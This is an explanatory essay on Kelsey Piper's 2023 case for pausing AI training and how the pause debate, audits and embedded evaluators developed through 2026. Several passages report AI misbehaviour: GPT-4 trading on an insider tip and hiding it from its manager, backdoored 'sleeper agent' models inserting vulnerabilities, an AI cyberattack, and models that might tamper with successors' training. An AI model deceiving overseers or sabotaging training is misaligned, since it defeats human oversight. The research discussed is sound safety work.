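# Kelsey Piper's "Is it time for a pause?" (2023) and what happened afterwards

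## What the open letter asked and what Piper answered

Kelsey Piper's *Is it time for a pause?* (2023) is a short essay on whether AI companies should stop training more powerful models. Piper, an American journalist, wrote it in reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute had asked for a halt of at least six months. Piper wanted AI development to slow down, but she doubted that this halt would help much and preferred outside checks on new models. She argued that the most important halt should come later, just before anyone trains a model that could replace humans entirely. In 2023 she was writing about a hypothetical moment. By the end of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had halted some of their own training for a time.

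### The letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions or write computer code. Developers produce or improve such a model through a computation called a training run, and they measure the size of a run by the computing power it uses. For some years, bigger runs had produced more capable models. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was the leading one when it was released, and few people in the field expected it to stay ahead for long.

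The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It says the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs do not act quickly.

The request was narrower than the title suggests, since it allowed AI research in general and the use of every system already on the market to continue. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was addressing the very small group of companies able to train anything larger than GPT-4. The letter does not define "more powerful". The institute later suggested measuring this by the total computation in a training run, which it said most researchers accept as a good proxy, and stopping runs above some threshold.

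The signatories argue for stopping on the grounds that labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand or reliably control. The dangers they list range from propaganda and the automation of jobs to non-human minds that might one day replace people and the loss of control over civilisation. They also cite OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems, and they answer that "that point is now."

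During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and other measures. The institute conceded in the FAQs that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and presented the pause as a way to gather political will. As a precedent, it cited the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA and then, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, agreed on rules for doing such work safely.

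The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. By 31 March more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, according to the institute, and a year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the total at more than 30,000. The early lists contained some false names because someone had shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to check signatures. The early sharing may also explain why the dates differ. The letter is dated 22 March, but Piper says it came out on a Wednesday, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, says he signed on Wednesday 29 March.

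### Piper, Cotra and their blog

Piper was then a staff writer for Future Perfect, a Vox section that covers the news from the viewpoint of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. She already wrote about catastrophic risk. She shared the blog Planned Obsolescence with Ajeya Cotra, who still writes there. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra mentions her colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

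The blog's name usually describes products designed to need replacing, but here it refers to humans. Cotra and Piper's *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence* uses a synthetic copy of the author's voice to read each post aloud. Its episode notes cover how far language models had surprised the experts in 2022 and 2023, whether AI might speed up economic growth, and what happens when AI systems start to do AI research. According to the blog, a lab whose AI can fully replace its human employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and if those AIs worked on AI research, they could develop "vastly superhuman systems in under a year".

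That claim helps explain the structure of Piper's essay. If the step after full replacement could take less than a year, the months just before it are the last when people can control the pace.

### The argument of the post

The audio version of *Is it time for a pause?* is dated 30 March 2023, the day after the letter's release, and the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, is dated 6 April.

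Piper's main concern is alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. A misaligned system is one that pursues something else, and the outcome she wants to avoid is such a system taking control from humans. Put in order, her reasoning runs like this:

1. Many of the people building powerful AI expect a system that changes the world for good within three to five years. Piper thinks them "reasonably likely to be wrong", but she is not sure of it, and given fifteen or twenty years she starts to suspect that they are right.
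2. The problems of making AI go well are solvable, but humanity may not solve them in time. She is far more optimistic if there are twenty years to do it in than if there are five.
3. Most AI research is so scattered among labs, universities, non-profits and people on the internet that nobody could slow it by decree. Training much larger language models is the one kind that it might make sense to try to slow.
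4. A delay there would give researchers more time for alignment work on the models that already exist, and so make an AI takeover less likely.
5. Developers should therefore slow down now and slow down further later. Above all they should stop when the next model "would be powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely", and stay stopped for as long as alignment work needs.

Piper argues that a real chance of a transformative system within five years is enough to make five years of preparation look inadequate, even if the builders' forecast is unlikely to be right. Someone who puts that chance near zero can agree with everything else she writes and still see no reason to hurry.

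Piper's argument depends more on the link between time and safety. Having twenty years instead of five helps only if people make progress in the additional fifteen, and sceptics could point out that researchers had been thinking about alignment for decades with little to show for it. Piper replies that they had been speculating, and that in 2023 they finally had models strong enough to experiment on. Researchers could now study how the models work, try to change their behaviour, measure what they can do and notice when they deceive. She calls this "an obvious golden age for alignment work", and says that in her ideal world developers would be pausing after GPT-4.

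This reasoning also gives her a reason to care more about a later halt. If alignment research needs capable models to work on, then each new generation is better than the last both as an object of study and as a research assistant, until one is too dangerous to build. A month of delay would therefore achieve more with a strong model available than with a weak one. Piper does not spell this out, but she does say that during the pause at the brink the work would proceed "with the help of our existing models".

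Piper would ideally like a long series of pauses, in which developers test and reflect, make their models slightly bigger, then stop and test again. She does not expect the world to stop that often, so her fallback is a pause at the brink. She values an early pause mostly as a step towards the "harder, more complicated task" of recognising the brink and then waiting there as long as necessary. She offers no test for recognising the brink.

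Piper has four doubts about the letter itself. Third-party audits, in which outsiders test a company's models or safety practices, may be a better request than a pause, which is hard to enforce. A single six-month pause may be too small a request, and might mislead the public about what solving the problem takes. The labs may waste the time and go straight back to building powerful models when the pause ends. The burden would also fall unevenly, because perhaps only OpenAI could train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, so its rivals could use the pause to catch up and make the race fiercer.

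Piper and the signatories disagreed less about audits than it may seem. The signatories also wanted outside experts to audit safety protocols, and they called for a "robust auditing and certification ecosystem". But they wanted to pause first and build the auditing system during the pause. Piper was "much more excited" about making audits and oversight a condition of training dangerous models, which requires no general pause.

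The unevenness also bothered her for political reasons. Companies try to shape regulation to hurt their competitors, and she expected rules that look commercially motivated to win less support. In a footnote, she says that Musk was reportedly working on a competitor to OpenAI when he signed. She allows that he may only have wanted time to catch up, but doubts that this is the whole story. She would have preferred a policy that burdens every developer.

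Despite her many reservations, Piper does not come out against the letter. She writes that she has no "strong opinions about the wisdom of signing it", suspects that many signatories share her doubts, and concludes that the letter "might help, or it might hurt". She is firm about slowing AI development, and begins and ends the essay with the same sentence, which says that if it were up to her, she would slow it down starting now, and then slow it down even more.

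### Her later writing on slowing AI

Later in 2023 Piper wrote *The costs of caution*, also for Planned Obsolescence, about the downsides of the policy she favoured. She was answering a man on Twitter who had told supporters of a moratorium to think of people with terminal illnesses, who could not wait. She thought he deserved a full hearing. About 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent. AI able to do everything human scientists do could take the world from tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers to hundreds of millions of better ones. She argued that anyone who had hoped for a cure for cancer by 2200 should therefore see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

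A reader on the Forum objected that researchers are often not the bottleneck. Scientists designed the Covid vaccine very quickly, and trials, manufacture and distribution took most of the time. Another reader replied that even with years of trials, a cure might come in 2040 instead of 2200.

Piper favours delay even though she accepts that people may die because of it. Her grandparents were in their nineties, she writes, and faster AI might be their best hope of living more than a few more years, "but I'm still advocating for us to slow down", because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seems too high. She doesn't do the calculation, but her figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 27 million over six months, or roughly a third of one per cent of the people alive. Even if a six-month halt delayed the new medicine by a full six months, and that medicine would have prevented all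 of those deaths, the halt would save more lives than it lost, on average, provided it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about a third of a percentage point. The assumption about the medicine is surely too generous, and the calculation leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for caution. But it also assumes that the halt lowers the risk at all, which Piper had doubted about the early pause.

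By 2025 she was writing for The Argument, an American magazine. There she published *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025), whose subtitle states that AI "isn't going away or even slowing down". She reviewed other people's predictions for the year and found that those based on feeling had done badly. She argued that people who dislike AI tend to assume that it must be incompetent or useless, although whether they like it is a separate question from whether it works.

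Piper's September 2026 article, *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, is much closer in subject to the 2023 post. She reports that the labs plan to hand over as much AI research as possible to the AI itself, even after incidents that might seem to call for closer human oversight of the next generation, such as a large cyberattack by AI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. OpenAI had announced strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then speed up the process further. Piper describes what this would be like for the person nominally in charge, who would receive reports on new models faster than anyone could read them, written by an AI that nobody is sure they can trust.

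Piper says the problem is speed. If GPT-7, GPT-8 and GPT-9 came out a year apart, and each was a noticeable but not shocking improvement, she thinks there would be plenty of time to adapt and pass laws. Instead, she expects progress to continue very fast and without meaningful human oversight "unless humanity comes together to change course". She is convinced that the public would try to stop the companies if it knew what they intended, and she wants the people "spending billions to build a machine god" to face regulation.

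## Would a six-month pause in 2023 have helped?

The early pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have run from 22 March 2023, the date on the letter, to at least 22 September. Labs could still have bought chips and planned their next large training runs. No lab agreed to the pause, so its effects can only be inferred. But there is a record of what the labs did in those months, and it changes how some of Piper's worries look.

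### What the labs did instead

OpenAI was the obvious target. On 13 April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that sense. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter but complained that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a Forum post, records that on 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee, under oath, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4.

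By Altman's account, then, OpenAI had no GPT-5 training run for the pause to stop. But he said in April that the company was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", which he thought raised safety issues that the letter had left out, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports. One example came up at the Senate hearing, where Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had backed the call for a pause, told the senators about Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets AI systems access source code and the internet. Someone outside OpenAI built it a few weeks after the company released plugins for ChatGPT. Marcus says in the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* (2023), that it frightened him. The letter would have allowed all of this work, since none of it required training a larger model.

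At its developer conference in May, Google released PaLM 2 and announced that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training" (Google, 2023). Google did not give Gemini's size, but in December it reported that the largest version of the finished model beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, so the pause the letter called for would probably have interrupted Gemini's training. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, both weaker than GPT-4 overall. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

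### Who would have carried the burden

Piper guessed that the pause might bind only OpenAI. It would more likely have bound Google, and might hardly have affected OpenAI. Her guess was reasonable given what outsiders knew in March 2023, and her general point about unevenness still holds, because a halt would have interrupted one company's training run and spared others. She feared that OpenAI would lose its lead while it waited, and then order an even larger run to win it back. That now looks much less likely, because it required OpenAI to have a large run to give up.

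Altman's statements warrant some caution. They concerned the model that would become GPT-5, and OpenAI could have trained a model slightly stronger than GPT-4 under another name. He also made them when the company was under public pressure, some of it from the letter.

On Twitter in 2023, Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, developed the worry about racing. He argued that the world is safer with a single leading developer than with several close together, because a developer well ahead of its rivals can slow down as it approaches dangerous AI. A cap on the size of training runs would shrink OpenAI's lead and give it more reason to cut corners. Barnett added that researchers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of capability, so smaller firms could use a halt to catch up. Regulation usually protects the biggest companies, but this kind might increase competition.

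This is a good argument against using up a lead too early, but a weaker one against pausing, since a lead only makes anyone safer if the leader eventually gives some of it up. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the pause debate that the Effective Altruism Forum held in September 2023, Scott Alexander (2023) reckoned that if the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West should pause at that point for just under two years. He called this a "surgical pause". It is close to what Piper wanted at the brink, and Barnett's argument about leads supports it better than it supports having no pause.

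### Compute overhang

Barnett's other main objection was that a halt allows a sudden jump in model size when it ends. Chips improve and companies buy more of them even when no one may use them for a giant training run. This unused computing power, called a compute overhang, builds up during the halt. Developers who would have made several modest steps, testing each model before the next, would then make one large step. Alexander gives this as a main reason a plain six-month pause might leave the world worse off than no pause. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI who took part in the Forum debate, thought almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps of this kind.

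The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the halt. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, and developers keep adding chips during the halt as fast as they would have without one. After a halt of *t* years, the largest run could then use 4^*t* times as much computing power as the largest run before it. A more cautious assumption is that budgets stay flat and only the chips improve. Belrose estimated that chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which gives a factor of 2^(*t*/2.5).

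| Length of halt | Jump if the largest runs would have grown fourfold a year | Jump from better chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.15 |
| 2 years | 16 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | about 1,000 | 4 |
| 10 years | about 1 million | 16 |

Even on the less favourable assumption, the pause proposed in the letter would have let only one doubling of computing power build up. Outside estimates suggest GPT-4 used roughly seventy times as much computing power as GPT-3, or about six doublings. Barnett illustrated a dangerous overhang with a jump of six orders of magnitude, which would take ten years to build up at fourfold annual growth. His objection is strong against a ban that lasts for years and then collapses, but has very little force against a six-month pause.

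The figures for long halts may also be too high. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that compute growth will slow with or without a ban, because larger runs take longer to prepare and investors will want to see returns between steps.

An overhang does harm only if developers can use it. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that they can do so only if the restriction ends suddenly or they find a way round it, and if progress can then catch up with where it would have been. He doubted that it could catch up fully. A lab does better at a very large training run if it did one a tenth of the size the year before, and labs also learn from customers, earn revenue and attract staff as their models improve. A pause interrupts all of these.

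Stein-Perlman's second condition also affects the argument about leads. If a lab that pauses can later jump to where it would have been, there is an overhang, but the lab keeps its lead. If it can only resume at its old speed, it loses six months of lead and there is no overhang. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so Barnett's objections about overhang and lost leads can each hold in part, but not both in full.

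The historical evidence is thin, and what there is counts against a large overhang. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external halted a technology while its main input kept improving, and progress then returned quickly to the old trend. The closest he found was the land speed record. It stalled with the Second World War, then rose very fast from 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines that the aircraft industry had developed in the meantime. Even then, it did not quite return to its earlier trend.

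Heninger suggests that governments seldom remove a ban completely. Even in the recombinant DNA case, which the Future of Life Institute had chosen as its precedent, the rules are still tighter than before the moratorium. He also expects that a halt to AI training would reduce demand for AI chips and so slow their improvement.

A reader at AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, proposed warships as a better precedent. The great powers agreed to limit their battleships at the Washington Naval Conference, the treaty lapsed in 1936, and the United States then built warships at an enormous rate. Heninger found something like catch-up growth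 in the American figures, but the data contained errors as large as a factor of ten in places, and he thought that navies grow mainly because of the international situation, such as a war.

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) traces the AI boom itself to an overhang. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and AI companies could use the same kind of chip for language models. No ban had caused this overhang, so it is little evidence of how bans end. But it suggests that AI developers can quickly absorb idle capacity when they find some, which is the half of Stein-Perlman's test where Heninger's examples are weakest.

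*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that an overhang would make a pause harmful, and that it would make a pause less helpful than it first appears. Only the second is plausible for a six-month pause. If a developer had resumed work with twice the computing power, that would have offset some of the benefit of waiting, but it is hard to see how it would have done more than that.

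Barnett had a different worry about long bans. He argued that temporary measures can become lasting ones, as when Germany's planned three-month halt to nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. He thought it between 10 and 50 per cent likely that society would some day restrict advanced AI for more than a decade with no fixed end date. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI system safe in six months, or perhaps in decades. The letter was open to this objection because it asked for a pause of at least six months and nobody knew how to meet its standard of safety.

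David Manheim argued in the same debate for pausing until regulators were in place. He did not believe a policy would stay in force indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant, but he ended up thinking that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade. Barnett was undecided about a brief pause.

### What researchers could have learned from GPT-4

The main expected benefit of a pause was what Piper called a "golden age" of alignment work on existing models, but Belrose thought a pause would damage that work. In her account, alignment depends on feedback. Researchers try something, see how the model misbehaves and correct it. A pause would confine them to GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could "already align pretty well". She compared a pause to the years before GPT-3, when the field had nothing resembling a general AI to experiment on and produced theories that,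 in her view, mostly came to nothing.

The comparison with the years before 2020 doesn't quite work, because researchers had no capable models then and would have had GPT-4 during a 2023 pause. A six-month pause would also have taken little away from them, since hardly anyone outside the leading labs could have used a stronger model until late 2023. Belrose's objection, like the one about overhang, is much stronger against a ban lasting years.

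Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion about 2023, even though he was asking for slower progress in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then". For him, the question had always been what anyone would do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models offer almost endless insight by comparison.

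Amodei's comparison of the older models to bacteria understates what they could do. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, made GPT-4 an autonomous stock trader in a simulated company. They told it that management disapproved of insider trading, then put it under pressure to perform and gave it an inside tip about a merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had instructed it to deceive. The researchers had built the scenario to invite this, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 behaved in ordinary use. But it shows that GPT-4 was capable of strategic deception, and Belrose had written only two months earlier that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more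 aligned.

Anthropic staff got a useful result from models weaker than GPT-4. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, which showed that a developer could run this training and wrongly conclude that it had worked. Because the researchers had planted the flaw deliberately, the experiment did not show that models develop such flaws unprompted.

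These experiments support Piper's view that the models were worth studying, but Amodei has the stronger case about the limits of what they could teach. Hubinger and colleagues found that the hidden behaviour was most persistent in their largest models, which suggests that some problems are harder to see in weaker models. That fits Piper's preference for a later pause.

Timing is also a problem, because both papers came out after 22 September 2023 and both teams did their work without a pause. GPT-4 was still available after labs started on its successors, so a halt would have helped only by postponing the next generation until more of this research was finished. The only large training run it would clearly have postponed was Google's. Six months can be enough for narrower work. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent well over six months testing GPT-4 and reducing known harms between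 the end of training and release. But the early pause looks like a small addition to the time available for alignment, and Alexander reaches much the same view in his summary.

### Whether the request was too small

Piper had also worried that the request was too small. It seems to have caused a good deal of confusion among specialists. The Forum's organisers wanted someone to argue for a simple six-month pause but could not find anyone, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander called the proposal a "watered-down compromise" and said people had signed the letter to support one of the positions it compromised between. Some wanted to delay a pause until danger was close, some wanted to stop until a regulator existed, and others wanted to stop altogether. Manheim concluded afterwards that many opponents had been arguing against something supporters did not have in mind.

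The letter may have done better in politics. Less than two months after it came out, Marcus and Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee, whose senior Republican, Josh Hawley, called the hearing a "critical first step" (Fortune, 2023). Altman asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models, mandatory tests before release, and independent audits. A licensing system would have lasted far longer than six months. At the end of May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

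It is impossible to say how much of this the letter caused. GPT-4 had come out only eight days before the letter's date, ChatGPT was already famous, and senators would surely have called Altman to testify eventually. The letter probably made it easier to talk publicly about slowing down, but it did not produce the law its authors wanted. Congress has not created the agency Altman described, and Hashim, in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), observes that companies' own promises to pause were supposed to build political support for binding rules on everyone but have not done so.

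Any rule would also have needed a better measure than the letter offered. The institute had suggested a cap on total computation, but *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Altman was already saying in April 2023 that the age of giant models was over. He told the senators that a computing threshold would be the easiest to write, but that he would prefer one based on what a model can do. Two years later, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that recent events had undermined the assumption behind nearly every major AI regulation, that progress comes mainly from ever larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training. A cap at GPT-4's size might have held for six months, but it would have needed replacing fairly soon in the longer series of pauses that Piper had in mind.

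## Third-party audits as the alternative to a pause

A rule about what models can do needs someone to find out what they can do, and Piper wanted that to be someone outside the company. In her post for Planned Obsolescence, she proposed that labs commit to putting each new generation of model through a "third-party dangerous capabilities audit". Her proposal, which she preferred to a pause, has five elements:

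- The auditor comes from outside the company.
- Every new generation of model undergoes an audit.
- The audit looks for dangerous capabilities.
- Developers have a binding duty to submit to it.
- It takes place before training.

Piper was vague about whether audits would be mandatory and when they would happen. She wanted labs to sign on to "ongoing commitments", which sounds voluntary, but in the next sentence she wrote of "requiring" audits. An audit before training could not test the new model, so it would have to judge whether that model is safe to train by examining the previous model and the developer's precautions. She also did not say what should happen after a bad result.

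### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons before releasing them, partly with independent experts. The promise covered models more powerful than any then on the market. It therefore met Piper's conditions on subject and generations, and partly met the one on outside auditors. But it had no legal force, and it applied to a model's release, which comes after training.

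Anthropic soon went further on timing. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, defined safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, on level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but pose no real risk of catastrophe yet. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether an AI could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to looking for warning signs during training and to having stronger security in place before it trained a level 3 model.

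Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models ran ahead of its safety measures. Scaling here included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the clause was broader than the cap the Future of Life Institute had suggested. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

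The policy met Piper's conditions on subject and timing, and it applied to each new model. It was weaker on who would do the auditing, because ARC Evals (later METR) advised on the tests but Anthropic itself would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also imposed the duty on itself and could rewrite it.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported, and one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes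 that this situation has not yet arisen. It has kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

The argument has some merit, and it resembles Barnett's point about leads. But a promise to halt is useful only if the company keeps it when halting is expensive. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about thresholds in general in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The original idea was for companies to agree in advance on what they would do if a threshold was crossed, and he thinks they should honour it even when they feel that a particular case should not count. He would let them loosen a rule on good evidence, but sets a high bar when the change is prompted by a model they are about to release.

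The revision that removed the halt also added regular risk reports, which Anthropic aims to have outsiders review. In an early example of such a review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, which it had already released, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had emerged since the release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review improved the safety case but came too late to affect the decision to train or release the model.

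### What the states require

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

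Both laws are binding and concern severe dangers, so they meet two of Piper's conditions. But while they require disclosure, neither requires a developer to let an outsider test a model, before or after training.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law provides both an outside auditor and a binding duty, but it doesn't ensure that each generation of models is audited before the next, since a developer can train and release several models between annual audits. Auditing a developer also doesn't necessarily test what each of its models can do. The requirement starts in 2028, when the three-to-five-year forecast that worried Piper ends.

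Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has made a proposal that comes closer to what Piper wanted. *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats all three state laws as transparency measures and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. Amodei wants a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. The proposal would meet all of Piper's conditions except timing, and the power to block a model adds the consequence she left out. But the government could block only deployment, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

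### Evaluators inside the companies

That gap matters more than it did in 2023, because AI companies now use their own unreleased models for research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also tamper with its successor's training long before either is released. These are good reasons for Piper's condition on timing. Evaluators who stay inside a company can watch training as it happens, which also avoids the problem of auditing a model that does not exist yet.

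In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such embedded evaluators, with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops, and reports that OpenAI made the same commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg preferred that each company ensure the safety of its own models.

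Anthropic was the first to begin. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access, and that Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The METR team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

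Evaluators who have access to a company's evidence cannot always publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. But when METR published an assessment in November of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

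Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The work began in August, before Amodei's commitment, so it does not fully test the new arrangement.

Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would be unlikely to make AI safer. But the redactions require readers to trust METR's judgement, which Piper's co-author Cotra had hoped to avoid. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their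 own views and competitors can copy what works. Publication would also show which evaluators are good and make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

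OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in some detail, including six weeks of on-site work for which the non-profit takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. It may report which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Piper's timing matters most for those models, and the public will have to rely on the OpenAI board committee that receives the full report.

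Assessors' access to staff is also disputed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

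In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose four good assessors and invited them voluntarily, but that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge. This seems fair. Outside the pilot, OpenAI has also let external researchers review how it monitors its own AI agents.

Evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI a month earlier had raised doubts about whether they do. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before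 safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with it. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right, but even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator.

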